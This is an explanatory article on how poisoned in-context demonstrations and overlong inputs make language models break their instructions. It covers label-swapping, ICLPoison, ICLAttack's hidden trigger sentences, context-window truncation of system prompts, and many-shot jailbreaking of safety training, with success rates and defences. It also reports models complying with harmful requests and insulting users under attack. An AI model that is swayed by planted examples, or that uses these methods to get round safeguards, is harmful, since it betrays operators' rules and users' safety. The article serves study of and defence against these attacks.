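# How poisoned examples and overlong inputs make language models depart from their instructions

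## Instructions, examples and the context window

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece that is likely to follow. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by putting written instructions ahead of the conversation. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as any worked examples, the customer's questions, and any documents that come with them. Someone can therefore steer an assistant against its instructions without changing the program. They can add examples of the unwanted behaviour, which the model then continues, or add so much text that the instructions are cut off, reduced to a line in a summary, or given less weight in the reply.

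### What a prompt contains

Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes text, often a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". The operator's instructions, messages, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions and the model's reply all count toward the limit. Several current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

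Applications divide this stream into messages and give each one a role, a label for where the text comes from. OpenAI (2024) listed five roles in the first version of its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave: platform, developer (formerly "system"), user, assistant and tool. The application, not the model, sets each role. The system prompt is the message that comes before the conversation and holds the operator's instructions.

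Instructions from different parties can clash, so model makers rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns each instruction a level of authority, and the model should prioritize the higher one, so a shop's rule outranks a customer's request. OpenAI (2025) adds that the model should obey both developers and users unless a request falls into a category that calls for a refusal or a safer partial answer. Examples are hard to rank this way because they are not explicit instructions. If a prompt contains eight replies in French but no instruction to write in French, the model has no lower-ranking instruction to set aside.

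### Trained behaviour and rules that exist only as text

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. If a developer has trained a model to refuse help with weapons, that tendency is stored in the weights and is present in every conversation. A rule such as "answer only in English" may exist only in a dozen tokens of the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as independent and stateless. Either the application or the provider's server has to send the model the rule and the earlier conversation with every request.

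An attacker can use overlong input to push a rule that exists only in the prompt out of the context window, but this cannot remove behaviour stored in the model's weights. Examples can work against both, because they influence the next reply alongside the prompt's instructions and the model's training.

Examples in a prompt influence a model through in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task or pattern from the examples with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They gave it worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, such as an English sentence with its French translation, followed by an unfinished example to complete. They usually used between 10 and 100 demonstrations because the context window held only 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA,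 a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the weights and typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from demonstrations or recognises a pattern from its training. In one of their tests, the model had to remove stray symbols from words. It performed better when they added a written description of the task, and better still with more demonstrations. The description and the demonstrations in that test specified the same task, whereas in the first method of steering they conflict.

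### A help desk that should answer only in English

Suppose a shop runs its online help desk on a language model. The staff who check the transcripts read only English, so the system prompt contains the sentence "Answer only in English." A customer writes in French to ask when a parcel will arrive. With nothing else in the prompt, the assistant replies in English.

Somebody could now insert eight more exchanges between the system prompt and the customer's question. In each, a customer asks something in French (can I return a lamp, do you deliver to Lyon) and the assistant answers in French. The rule is still at the top of the prompt, unchanged, but the model now has a pattern to continue. If the pattern influences the model more than the rule does, the ninth answer will also be in French. Each of the eight exchanges is a poisoned demonstration, meaning one that somebody has chosen or altered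 to make the model break its instructions or give wrong answers. None of them contains anything that a filter for dangerous content is designed to block.

An overlong input can also steer the model, without any examples. The customer attaches the French manual of a washing machine and asks, in French, how to clean the filter. If the application allows 8,000 tokens in all and reserves 500 for the reply, 7,500 are left for the input. The system prompt takes 40 tokens, the conversation so far 460 and the manual 7,400, which makes 7,900, or 400 too many. If the application makes room by cutting the oldest text, it removes the first 400 tokens, including the whole system prompt. The model then has a French conversation and a French manual but no rule about language, so a reply in French is the natural continuation.

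The two failures look the same to the customer but need different fixes. Stronger wording might help in the first case, where the rule is present but has too little influence. It would not help in the second, because the model never receives the rule.

Truncation means cutting text to make the rest fit, and how easily it removes a rule depends a good deal on the software around the model. *Context window overflow*, a post on Amazon Web Services' security blog, describes a window of only 20 tokens, ten of which hold the operator's prompt. An overlong user message pushes that prompt out token by token, until the reply follows the message instead. The post treats this first-in, first-out behaviour as a property of all context windows, which is too sweeping. Anthropic's API returns an error when the input alone exceeds the window, though Anthropic notes that chat applications can drop the oldest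 text first. *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the two settings that OpenAI offers developers. By default an oversized request fails, while under "auto" the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation.

A developer can therefore protect the shop's rule by sending the whole system prompt each time and trimming only the conversation. This doesn't protect a rule that a user gave in the chat, such as "ask before deleting", because it may be in the part that is trimmed first. Many applications now summarise old conversation instead of cutting it (compaction), but the summary can omit a rule. Anthropic also warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, so a long input can cause trouble even when it fits in the context window.

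### Who can write into the prompt

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's input as any text outside the developer's prompt. This input can come from any actor in the system. For the help desk, at least four actors can supply it, and they do not all have the same access.

A customer can type anything into a user message, including a made-up series of questions and answers, but usually cannot submit the answers as assistant messages. Anil, Durmus and colleagues make this point in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, their study of attacks that use up to hundreds of demonstrations to override safety training. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not accept invented dialogue histories, so the plain form of that attack requires access through a programming interface. Filling the context window is easier, because anyone who can attach a manual or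 keep a conversation going can do it, up to whatever limit the application sets.

A developer who supplies the message history has the fullest access to both methods. OpenAI explains to developers how to continue a conversation by resending it as alternating user and assistant messages. A developer can also write assistant messages that no model produced, and can send as much history as the window holds. The shop has no motive to attack its own rule, and a hostile developer is more likely to target behaviour that the model maker trained into the model. But the shop could poison its prompt by accident, for instance by pasting in old transcripts from a Brussels branch where the staff answered in French.

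A person can also plant examples without ever speaking to the assistant. Some applications keep a collection of solved cases, look up those closest to the new question and insert them as demonstrations. Anyone who can add entries to the collection can plant French replies in it, whether a member of staff or a customer whose highly rated conversations the shop saves automatically. This method is well suited to steering the model by example. It can also crowd out a rule, but only if the application doesn't limit the size or number of the entries it retrieves, because retrieved text takes up space in the context window like any other text, as AWS points out.

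The author of a web page or tool result is furthest from the conversation. When the assistant opens a page or calls another program, the returned text enters the window, usually under the tool role. A very long page can displace the shop's rule even though its author has never heard of the shop. The page can also include questions with French answers, but these arrive as quoted material rather than as the assistant's own earlier replies, so the model may treat them differently. The customer may not see any of this text. Anthropic reminds users that they are not the only ones whose writing fills the window, and also cites notes that Claude wrote in an earlier conversation, which the application inserts before the user's first message.

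### Poisoned demonstrations and poisoned training data

Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe an attacker tampering with a model's training data, which Rao and colleagues treat as a separate line of work. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights. The attacker has to act before or during training, the effect reaches everyone who uses the model, and removing it may require retraining. A poisoned demonstration works while the model is in use and affects only requests whose prompts contain it. It doesn't change the weights, so the eight French exchanges have no effect on later requests once they are removed from the prompt.

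A planted entry in a store of examples is a fault in the prompt, and deleting the entry fixes it. But because the entry can return in thousands of prompts over many months, the shop may mistake it for a fault in the model. If a developer later trains a model on saved conversations that contain the planted replies, that model's weights will carry the effect.

### From few-shot learning to the in-context attack

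Brown and colleagues presented putting examples in the prompt in 2020 as a convenient way to set a task without collecting a training set. It became a recognised method of attack in May 2023, when Rao and colleagues named "few-shot hacking" in a catalogue of jailbreaks, which they defined as malicious text meant to turn a model away from its developer's intent. The attacker supplies several examples with wrong answers, such as friendly sentences labelled "negative", and the model labels the next sentence in the same inverted way. Under this definition, a jailbreak doesn't have to harm anyone. In one of their examples, a user asks an English-to-Spanish translation tool for Hindi and gets it, which is close to the help desk's French reply. The catalogue is more useful than the success rates that accompany it, because the team scored outputs with a simple program and again with GPT-4, and the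 two methods gave different results for about 39% of them.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (October 2023) used the idea against safety training and called it an "in-context attack". They paired harmful requests with answers that complied, and placed up to 20 such pairs before a new harmful request, which could concern a different subject. On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, a 2023 version of GPT-4 never complied after one demonstration. The attack succeeded 1% of the time after five demonstrations, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. On a second collection, HarmBench, the rate rose less, from 11% with no attack to 65% with twenty demonstrations. Three smaller open models had windows of about 4,000 tokens and could not hold twenty. Llama 2 had room for only ten because its system message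 was so long, and with ten it complied with 58% of the AdvBench requests. In most of these series the success rate was still rising when no more demonstrations would fit. Anil and colleagues, who credit Rao and colleagues with proposing the attack and Wei and colleagues with studying it, used hundreds of demonstrations once longer windows allowed it.

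## A few altered examples in classification tasks

Anyone who reads the prompt can see the wrong labels in the few-shot hacking that Rao and colleagues described. In 2024, two groups of researchers instead left the labels correct and altered the text around them, in prompts with five to about twelve demonstrations. Both worked mainly on classification, in which a model sorts a text into one of a few categories.

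Suppose a film website uses a model to sort its reviews. The prompt begins "Label each review positive or negative" and then gives four examples. "The cast is wonderful" and "I laughed throughout" are labeled positive, while "The plot makes no sense" and "Two dull hours" are labeled negative. The prompt ends with a new review for the model to label. The crudest way to tamper with this prompt is to swap the labels on the examples, and for a while researchers disagreed about whether that would work.

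### Whether wrong labels mislead a model

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Scores fell by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification. Demonstrations with random labels still worked better than none. The models seemed to use other information in them, such as which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how the answer is laid out. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, usually more than randomizing the labels did.

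Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, and listed model size among the factors that determine how well a model copes with noisy labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) also focused on size in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models 32 demonstrations of two-label tasks with every label swapped, so that positive examples were marked negative and negative ones positive. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a result well below 50% means that a model has adopted the swapped meaning. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

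The two findings are compatible. In a two-label task, a random label is right half the time, so random labels give a model that can already tell a good review from a bad one no competing rule to follow. Swapped labels are consistently wrong, so a capable model can learn a rule from them. The groups also tested different models. Min and colleagues' largest model was GPT-3, and Jerry Wei and colleagues found that even fully swapped labels lowered GPT-3's accuracy only to the level of guessing. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the classification performance of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10%.

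Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy with swapped labels, while Flan-PaLM, the same model trained to follow instructions, did no worse than guessing. But text-davinci-002 belongs to an instruction-trained family too, so this training doesn't reliably protect a model.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4% of film reviews correctly with a written instruction alone, 92.5% with eight correct demonstrations, and 47.4% with eight demonstrations that had swapped labels. The paper's main claim, that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, is based on an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both when they differ, so the rate would be zero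 for any model.

At 47.4% accuracy, the model had neither adopted the swapped meaning nor kept the ordinary one, even though the prompt included the instruction to classify the review. That is enough for an attacker who only wants to make the classifier useless. On film reviews, a single swapped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

### ICLPoison: small changes of wording

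A person checking the film website's prompt would notice swapped labels at once. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (May 2023) therefore studied small, less conspicuous changes to the demonstrations. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind called ICLPoison and described themselves as the first to study data poisoning in in-context learning.

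The attacker can edit part of the collection from which an application draws its demonstrations, but doesn't know which model the application uses, how many demonstrations it inserts, how it formats them or what users will ask. The labels stay the same, and each example may change by at most five words, five characters or five extra tokens at the end.

To choose the changes, ICLPoison uses the model's internal representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Earlier research suggested that the hidden state of the prompt's last token encodes the task that the model has inferred from the demonstrations. If a new wording moves that state far enough, the model should lose track of the task. For an original example x and an altered version x′, He and colleagues measure the distortion as

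D(x, x′) = the minimum, over all layers l, of ‖ hₗ(x)/‖hₗ(x)‖ − hₗ(x′)/‖hₗ(x′)‖ ‖

where hₗ is the hidden state of the last token at layer l. Dividing each state by its own length puts all the layers on the same scale. Taking the minimum means that a change scores well only if it disturbs every layer. The group had found, by adding random noise to Llama 2, that disturbing all the layers did more damage than disturbing a single important one.

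To choose which words to replace with synonyms, the attacker first joins the example to a stand-in question, since the real questions are unknown, and deletes each word in turn to see how far the hidden states move. For each of the five words with the largest effect, the attacker then tries several close synonyms and keeps whichever causes the largest distortion. In the film prompt, "Two dull hours" might become "Two dreary hours", though that particular swap would probably do nothing.

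He and colleagues tested models on five tasks: classifying the mood of film reviews, of lines of poetry and of Twitter messages, identifying the topic of news items, and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. They used six open models with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and included five demonstrations in each prompt. When every example in the collection had been altered, the percentage of correct answers on film reviews was as follows:

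| Model | No attack | Synonyms | Characters | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.6 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.8 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 95.1 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |

The severe results in the Llama 2 row come from changes that He and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 itself, which an attacker who doesn't know the model cannot do. For the two OpenAI models, whose hidden states are not public, they reused the changes made for Llama 2. This is closer to the attack as they define it, and GPT-4 lost between 4 and 16 points across the five tasks. Other open models lost more than 30% on film reviews with the same changes.

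The 18.5% accuracy is also oddly low. A model guessing at random between two labels should score near 50%, as LLaMA-3.1 did with swapped labels. To score so far below that, a model must either systematically reverse the labels or often produce something that isn't a label. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two failures, which would affect the film website very differently.

Altering a whole collection of examples would be hard for an attacker. When 10% of the examples were altered, Llama 2's accuracy fell by over 7%, and when 20% were altered, it fell by 15%. If an application draws five examples at random from a collection with 10% altered, 59% of its prompts will contain no altered examples (0.9 to the fifth power). Most of the drop in accuracy must therefore come from the other 41%.

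In the same experiments, He and colleagues also tested random labels for comparison. They put the loss at less than 7%, citing Min and colleagues, but in their own results this loss was small on film reviews and larger on some other tasks. On Twitter messages, with four possible labels, random labels lowered Llama 2's score from 73.1% to 43.6%. GPT-J, which both groups tested, lost 8.9 points on average over the five tasks. Part of the difference between the two groups' results may be because He and colleagues used five demonstrations instead of 16, and because a random label is right only a quarter of the time when there are four to choose from.

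### ICLAttack: a hidden trigger

ICLPoison lowers accuracy in general. If someone applied it to the film website's four demonstrations, the model would mislabel reviews of every kind. The staff could discover the problem by testing the model on a hundred reviews whose labels they already know.

A hidden trigger, usually called a backdoor, would pass that check. Suppose the attacker leaves the two positive demonstrations alone and adds "I saw it on a Tuesday" to the end of both negative ones. All four labels are still correct. The model labels "A warm and funny film" positive, but it may label "A warm and funny film. I saw it on a Tuesday" negative. The demonstrations fit two rules equally well. One is to label every review by the reviewer's opinion, and the other is to do the same except when the added sentence appears, and then label the review negative. These rules give different answers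 only for favourable reviews that contain the sentence, so testing the model on a hundred ordinary reviews would not reveal the trigger.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested this design, which they call ICLAttack. Their attacker has far more access than He and colleagues assumed and writes the entire prompt, while users can only submit texts. Their example is a spam filter that a company rents from an outside supplier. ICLAttack leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a 2023 backdoor for in-context learning required fine-tuning.

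The tasks were to classify film reviews, detect offensive tweets and identify news topics. Prompts held about ten to twelve demonstrations, of which the attacker altered four to six. Zhao and colleagues added the trigger to every text whose true label differed from the one the attacker wanted, then counted how often the model gave the attacker's label. On film reviews, OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, did so 99.8% of the time. With the altered demonstrations, its accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 91.3%, compared with 91.2% when the demonstrations were unaltered. Falcon-180B, the largest model they tested, gave the attacker's label 86.6% of the time.

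A trigger sentence might sway a model by itself, so a comparison with clean demonstrations is important. Zhao and colleagues reported this control for three OPT models. With the trigger in the review but not in the demonstrations, OPT-6.7B gave the attacker's label in only 2.6% of cases. They also reported 100% success for several models on offensive tweets, where the attacker wanted the label "not offensive". That figure is harder to interpret because the models classified only 70 to 77% of tweets correctly to begin with, and may have labeled some offensive ones "not offensive" without any trigger.

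The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's position. OPT-6.7B followed the trigger sentence 99.8% of the time when it came at the end of the demonstrations and the review, 36.2% when it came at the beginning, and 19.8% when it was placed at random. An outsider who can only insert a phrase somewhere in a text would therefore succeed much less often than the highest reported rates. In a second version, the attacker uses the wording that introduces the label as the trigger, for instance "This sentence was" in place of "It was". Because the attacker also controls the wording around the user's text, this version can work on any review. It succeeded 96.0% of the time on average across five OPT models.

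Small models were no safer. OPT-1.3B followed the trigger sentence 98.7% of the time, although models of about that size tend to resist swapped labels. This is probably because the model can treat the trigger as one more sign of a negative review without giving up what "negative" means. If so, the resistance that Jerry Wei and colleagues found in small models gives little protection against an attacker who keeps the labels correct.

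Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on one recent commercial model, GPT-4, using a task of summarising short Chinese texts, and reported a 92.7% success rate. They also changed the labels and added biased instructions in that test, so it doesn't show that correctly labelled demonstrations alone can plant a trigger in GPT-4.

### Filtering, rewriting and outvoting

An application could try to filter out text that looks odd. A common measure is the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens, where each token's value is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives it. Higher values mean less expected text. He and colleagues call this average the perplexity score. On film reviews, clean examples averaged 5.5, those with synonyms 6.7, those with altered characters 7.5 and those with extra tokens 7.8. The clean average had a standard error of 1.2, so a filter strict enough to stop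 the synonyms would probably also discard many clean reviews. He and colleagues did not calculate a detection rate from the scores.

Paraphrasing worked better. When GPT-4 rewrote the demonstrations before Llama 2 processed them, accuracy on film reviews recovered from 20.4% to 80.2% for extra tokens, from 26.8% to 60.2% for altered characters, and from 18.5% to 52.1% for synonyms. Rewriting removes the meaningless tokens but keeps the meaning of the text and, apparently, much of the effect of the synonyms. It also lowered accuracy with clean demonstrations from 88.6% to 83.1%.

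Defences against ICLAttack have a harder job because the trigger is an ordinary sentence. Zhao and colleagues tried five of them on film reviews, with these averages over five OPT models, in per cent:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 91.7 |
| Removing unexpected words | 87.0 | 88.4 |
| Translating into German and back | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| Rebuilding the sentence structure | 67.7 | 79.1 |
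| Adding clean demonstrations | 83.7 | 92.0 |
| Adding a corrective instruction | 94.4 | 90.1 |

Translation achieves almost nothing because it leaves a plain trigger sentence about film-going mostly intact. Rebuilding the sentences works best, but it lowers accuracy on clean reviews by more than twelve points. Adding clean demonstrations avoids that loss, but its average result depends heavily on one model. The attack's success rate against OPT-30B fell from 85.2% to 52.8%, while OPT-6.7B still followed the trigger 99.2% of the time. The extra instruction meant to correct the trigger's influence had no measurable benefit, so in these tests it worked less well than the clean demonstrations.

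Voting is an older defence for training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes training several classifiers on separate parts of the data and letting them vote, on the assumption that the poisoned items are too few to sway the majority. Someone could do the same with a prompt by dividing twelve demonstrations into six pairs, asking the model once with each pair and taking the most frequent answer. One altered demonstration could then corrupt only one vote. ICLAttack alters four to six, enough to reach most or all of the pairs, although a single altered example in a pair may be too weak to plant a trigger. No known study has tested voting over demonstrations.

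### Repeats on newer models and retrieved examples

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to repeat these attacks. Krishna Kumar's covers swapped labels on small open models, but not subtle rewording or triggers. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, set out to apply ICLPoison's idea to tweets about a respiratory virus, with five demonstrations and three possible labels. They write that a placeholder function simulated the model's predictions, so the study is no evidence about how a real model behaves. They report that small changes to the demonstrations altered 67% of the predictions, and that accuracy rose from 33% with clean demonstrations to 37% with poisoned ones. Random guessing would give similar results, since a guess among three labels would be right a third of the time and two independent guesses would disagree two thirds of the time.

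The more worrying gap concerns applications that look up their examples in a database. He and colleagues motivate their work with such a system, in which an attacker tampers with reviews of a particular brand, but they drew the demonstrations in their experiments at random. A lookup picks the closest entries, so an attacker who altered only the reviews of one brand could fill every example slot in prompts about that brand with altered reviews while changing a tiny fraction of the database. The figures for 10% and 20% of altered examples may therefore understate the danger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into five groups, including pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval, but has no group for demonstrations in a prompt.

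## Hundreds of examples against safety training

Altered film reviews mislead a model about a task it would do anyway, but enough examples can also make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse for safety. In a study that Anthropic released in April 2024, Anil and colleagues measured how many examples this takes. By then, some models had context windows of a million tokens, more than enough for hundreds of examples.

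### The prompts, the tests and the two measures

Each attack prompt is one long invented conversation in which a user asks for things that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, and the assistant complies. The prompt contains up to 256 of these exchanges, each with a different request, and ends with a request for the model under attack to answer. Anil and colleagues generated the earlier replies with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They shuffled the exchanges and sent the whole conversation as a single query.

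The researchers used three sets of questions. For the first, they generated about 10,000 requests that would break the usage policies of large AI companies, in four categories such as deception and discrimination, and checked 200 from each category by hand. The second consists of yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the answer that displays the trait counts as harmful. The third contains 568 harmless everyday questions, and the demonstrations answer questions of this kind with insults. This third test is the most similar to the help desk with its eight French exchanges, because the final question is harmless and the examples change only the manner of the reply.

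Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions. They left out Google's models, which did not provide the token probabilities needed for one of the measures.

The simpler measure is the share of the model's replies that a classifier judges harmful. For the malicious requests, the classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen hand-labelled examples. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers.

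The other measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Here the model doesn't write anything. The researchers take a harmful reply that already exists and calculate how likely the model was to produce exactly that text:

NLL = average of −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)

The pairs q₁, a₁ to qₙ, aₙ are the n demonstrations, q* is the final question and a* is the harmful reply. The average is taken over many final questions and sets of demonstrations. A lower value means the harmful reply is more likely. This measure can reveal a change that counting harmful replies would miss. If a few more demonstrations raise a model's rate of harmful replies from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000, a test with 200 attempts will probably find none before or after the change.

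### Results with five to 256 demonstrations

Anil and colleagues summarise their results on Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack fails completely with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is a generous word for the malicious requests. These are the percentages of harmful replies in the four categories:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
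|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Even with 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 refused most of the violent or hateful requests and more than a quarter of the deceptive ones. But an attacker who can try several times doesn't need a success rate near 100%. With eight or fewer demonstrations, the rate never exceeded 1.2%. The team used the same final requests at every prompt length, so easier requests cannot explain the rise.

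The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team saw no plateau up to that length. They gave no error bars because they preferred to use their computing budget on more datasets. Every percentage they report is a whole number of 256ths, which suggests that they tested 256 requests per category. For rates near 50%, that would give a sampling error of about six points either way. Between 128 and 205 demonstrations, three categories rose by 10 to 22 points, but discrimination rose by only three, so it may have been levelling off.

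Insults took far fewer examples. About eight demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and with 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. Perhaps it was trained less against rudeness than against helping with crimes, or perhaps a tone is easier to copy than a willingness to explain something dangerous.

On the psychopathy questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers close to 100% for all five models. This is the broadest result in the study, since it covers models from four developers, but it also comes from the easiest test. The reply is a single word, and a model that picked at random would give the harmful one about half the time. Agreeing with a callous statement is also very different from writing usable instructions for a crime.

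### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted the NLL against the number of demonstrations, they found the same type of curve on every task:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

The number of demonstrations is n. C determines how high the curve starts, because with one demonstration n^(−α) equals 1 and the NLL is C + K. The exponent α determines how fast the curve falls as demonstrations are added. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt grows.

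If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The results for all five models followed such a line once the prompt contained enough demonstrations.

To apply the formula to the help desk, suppose a customer asks a yes-or-no question in French, and we want the probability that the model replies with the single word "Oui", which breaks the shop's rule. Take the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Multiplying by n^(−0.5) is the same as dividing by √n, so the NLL is 8/√n. The probability is e^(−NLL), where e is about 2.718.

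| French exchanges in the prompt | NLL | Typical probability of "Oui" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of exchanges halves the NLL. This decline is steady, but a tester counting French replies would think there was a threshold. With one exchange, a hundred trials would probably produce no French replies, and with four they would produce about two. The tester might conclude that examples don't work, although the NLL has already fallen from 8 to 4, more than half of the way to 0.5. The same kind of steady decline may explain the difference between 5 and 256 demonstrations on Claude 2.0.

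The three constants affect a model's defence differently. Doubling C to 16 makes the attacker need 256 exchanges instead of 64 to bring the NLL down to 1. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises that number from 64 to 4,096. Setting K to 1 limits the probability to 37%, however long the prompt is. For this reason, Anil and colleagues judged training-based defences by whether they changed the exponent α or the floor K. The defences they tried mostly just raised C, which sets where the curve starts.

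The "typical probability" is a geometric mean, because the NLL is an average of logarithms. Very unlikely replies therefore lower it sharply. If "Oui" has a probability of 90% after one question and 0.1% after another, the ordinary average is about 45%, but the typical probability is 3%.

The conversion from NLL to probability is also hard to interpret for long replies. A reply's NLL is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, and it reaches the hundreds for paragraph-length answers to malicious requests. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about one in 10¹⁷⁴, but that is the probability of one exact wording. A model can comply in many other words, so Claude 2.0 could comply with about a third of the requests in some categories while the NLL stayed that high. For long answers, the curve therefore shows the direction of change, but measuring the rate of harmful replies requires counting them.

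The formula also has no finite value when the prompt contains no demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues tried C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another constant fitted to the data. This version equals C + K with no demonstrations and stays fairly flat until n approaches n_c. It fit the psychopathy results well even for small n, although an extra constant usually improves a fit.

### Harmless tasks, larger models and unfamiliar topics

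The same type of curve appeared on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including tests of general knowledge, logic and common sense. For these, Anil and colleagues used the base model of Claude 2.0, which had not been trained as an assistant. They took the resemblance as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. The resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated processes can follow power laws, but it fits with how the attack works.

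If the attack is a form of in-context learning, models that learn better from examples should be easier to attack. The team tested this on five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply, and their curves had larger exponents (α). Going from 16 to 64 demonstrations halves the NLL when α = 0.5 and cuts it to a quarter when α = 1.

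The link with size doesn't hold for every task, however. In tests on an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, Anil and colleagues fitted another formula to results on questions about common misconceptions and on school mathematics problems. In that formula, size affects only the floor, not the exponent. It matched both sets of results well but apparently failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models may therefore learn only some patterns faster.

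Attackers cannot easily write demonstrations about information they don't have, so it matters whether examples on one topic can weaken a model's refusals on another. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone had little effect, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included it. Deception was the most favourable case for the attacker. For most of the other categories, leaving out the topic of the final request weakened the attack, though it still improved steadily as the prompt grew. Anil and colleagues suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might work on any request, but four categories are too few to establish that.

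Changing the format of the dialogue did not stop the attack, and combining it with other jailbreaks often made it stronger.

### A second test and the limits of the first

Another part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separate code and 200 requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Wei and colleagues had also used. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best earlier method tested on that model. Both figures come from automated judging. Anil and colleagues used GPT-4, whose judgments matched HarmBench's own labels in 91% of cases.

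The 31% is close to the lowest of the four rates in the first experiment at the same number of demonstrations. The team thought it might be an underestimate, because some types of request were rare in HarmBench and so supplied few of the examples. Demonstrations from the same category as the final request also helped, especially in short prompts. This is consistent with the result on varied examples, because variety helps an attacker who can't match the topic.

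All five models in the main experiments date from 2023. The team also ran the plain attack through a developer interface, so the reported rates do not measure how often it would work if a customer typed a fake conversation into the help desk's message box.

### Whether length or content does the work

A prompt with 256 demonstrations contains more examples of bad behaviour than one with five, and it is also much longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effects of number and length, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They tested open Llama and Qwen models from 2024, along with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests that models refused without an attack.

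Each prompt began with an instruction. In one version this was a plain request to be helpful, and in two others it was a hostile text telling the model to drop its restrictions. The plain version is the closest to the original attack. With harmful demonstrations of about 250 tokens each, 512 of which filled the window, it succeeded in the following percentages of cases:

| Model | 128 demonstrations | 256 | 512 |
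|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 10.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
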